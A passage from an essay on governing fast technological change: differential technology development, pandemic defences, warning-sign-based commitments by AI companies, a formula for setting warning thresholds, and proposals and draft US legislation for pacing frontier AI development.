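One way to reconcile speed with democracy is to divide the decision. The British government sets a target for inflation, and a committee at the Bank of England changes interest rates to meet it. Similarly, a parliament could decide after public debate how much risk is acceptable, and let experts judge whether a particular experiment exceeds it. This is harder for new technologies, because the chance of a laboratory disaster can't be measured every month as inflation is. Experts would have to publish their reasons and face people with the time and money to dispute them.

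If ten groups can each veto the release of a dangerous design, a mistake is less likely, but it may last longer if each can also veto an emergency order to stop. Affected groups could have a strong say in whether to take an irreversible step, without all having to agree before anyone can halt it.

### Building protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people from them. Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, for example by preventing a DNA-making machine from producing a dangerous sequence. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm without changing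 the risky technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as some of the gases that replaced CFCs do.

Good defences delay C, because governments can still act effectively after a release. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2024 Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

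Critics can object that this strategy brings back the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. To speed up protective technologies, someone has to know which technologies are protective, and that isn't always obvious. The bird flu experiments on ferrets were meant to help the world prepare for a pandemic, and missile defences can make war more likely.

Some protective technologies avoid most of this problem because they are hard to misuse and work against many hazards. An air filter in a school removes some of an airborne virus whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. The filter also meets Collingridge's third criterion, because the school loses little if no pandemic comes and the children still catch fewer colds. A few hazards have no good defence in sight, including a nuclear explosion and mirror bacteria that have already spread through soil.

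If governments wait for a specific threat before building defences, the defences will probably fall further behind as invention gets faster, because AI does little to speed up building vaccine factories or fitting millions of filters. Defences installed beforehand work from the first day of a threat, however fast invention is. Private companies have little reason to pay for them, because they can't charge people for preventing an epidemic.

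### Commitments that depend on a warning sign

A conditional commitment names a warning sign in advance and sets out what will happen when it appears. For example, a government could announce that all work on large mirror molecules will need a licence as soon as any laboratory makes a working mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Politicians can argue about the rule while the danger is still remote and few companies have money at stake. Once the sign appears, officials only have to confirm it and carry out the plan, so R could fall from years to weeks.

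AI companies have made commitments of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of ability that required them, though it hadn't established this. It is sensible to treat such uncertainty as a warning sign when proof takes a long time, as it does in trials of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

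Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a newer proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Under it, AI companies would adopt common limits based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, wants shared measures but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss to set a limit. Pretraining loss would be an especially poor warning sign for biology, because a model learns much of its skill at solving scientific problems in the second stage of training, which this loss doesn't measure.

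Few existing rules identify the warning signs that should lead to action. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent AI frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four allow for change, but none specifies what information would prompt it. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses but doesn't make clear what evidence would justify adding or removing one. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But when a rule is vague, people are left to argue about whether to act once the danger has arrived and they have the least time.

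A warning sign can also come too late. If a dangerous ability grows steadily, the sign has to be low enough to allow for the gap between tests and for the response:

warning level = dangerous level × 2^(−(T + R)/d)

Here T is the time between tests, R is the response time and d is the time the ability takes to double. If tests are six months apart, the response takes six months and the ability doubles every year, the warning level should be half the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every three months, the warning level should be one-sixteenth of the dangerous level.

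A warning level this low will cause false alarms, so the first step should impose little burden. A government could begin with more frequent tests and keep heavy restrictions for later signs. If a larger speedup cut the doubling time to one month, then by the same formula a slow institution would have to set its warning level at about 1/4,000 of the dangerous level, where the sign might be almost no evidence of danger.

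Some hazards cause no visible harm until they cause a disaster. For these, warning signs have to come from measuring what an AI model or a laboratory can do, before anyone uses that ability to cause harm. Someone independent has to take the measurements, because a company may keep a warning to itself, as the makers of PFAS did. A company can also rewrite its own commitments when a competitor gets ahead, so important commitments should be in law or in a contract that others can enforce.

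### Slowing AI itself

Governments could also slow AI development, the source of the speedup. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The debate is mostly about the dangers of AI systems themselves, but slower progress in AI would also slow some of the inventions it makes possible. The introduction to a series by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use for the extra time.

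In the model, a slowdown widens the control window without changing R. If a limit on AI reduced a fourfold speedup to a twofold one, the window would grow from 18 months to three years. That is still too short for an institution that takes four years to respond, so governments would also have to respond faster.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three methods and recommends combining them in sequence:

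- Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that go into developing AI.
- Safety gates stop further development until it meets a standard.
- Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time.

He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. They would weaken even if everyone obeyed them. At threefold a year, the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a fixed number of chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years.

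In November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government power to set such limits. A later draft, quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let a federal centre for AI standards make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their most advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, promises emergency powers and a law that can adapt as the technology changes.

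The draft has one Republican sponsor and is far from becoming law. If it passed, the government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other powers would begin only after 18 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found that leading models' skill at designing AI experiments was doubling every three months. If that continued for those 18 months, leading models would be 64 times as good by their measure when the limits on growth began.

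The most common objection to slowing AI development is that rivals will not slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He still wants to slow it down by setting legal speed limits and trying to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. His company has an interest in the outcome, since limits would restrict it but might also protect its lead.

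Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, and they would have weaker models to learn from or steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but they also do their own research and would gradually catch up. A slowdown in one country would therefore give its government only a limited time in which it could negotiate. Any agreement would also need inspection, which could start with large computing centres because they are easier to find than copied files.

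Slower AI would delay vaccines and toxicity predictions as well as dangerous designs, which would do real harm if hazard research needs AI more than invention does. Governments could reduce that harm by restricting only the most dangerous abilities, for example by keeping certain virus data out of training. Leicht adds that even people who dislike regulation may have a reason to support pacing, because if AI overwhelms public institutions, frightened politicians may shut down laboratories or take control of the industry.

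A limit on new models would not slow invention immediately. Scientists with a backlog of untested ideas could spend years working through it with existing models. If a model from 2027 made a dangerous laboratory technique cheap, a limit that began in 2028 would not reverse that.
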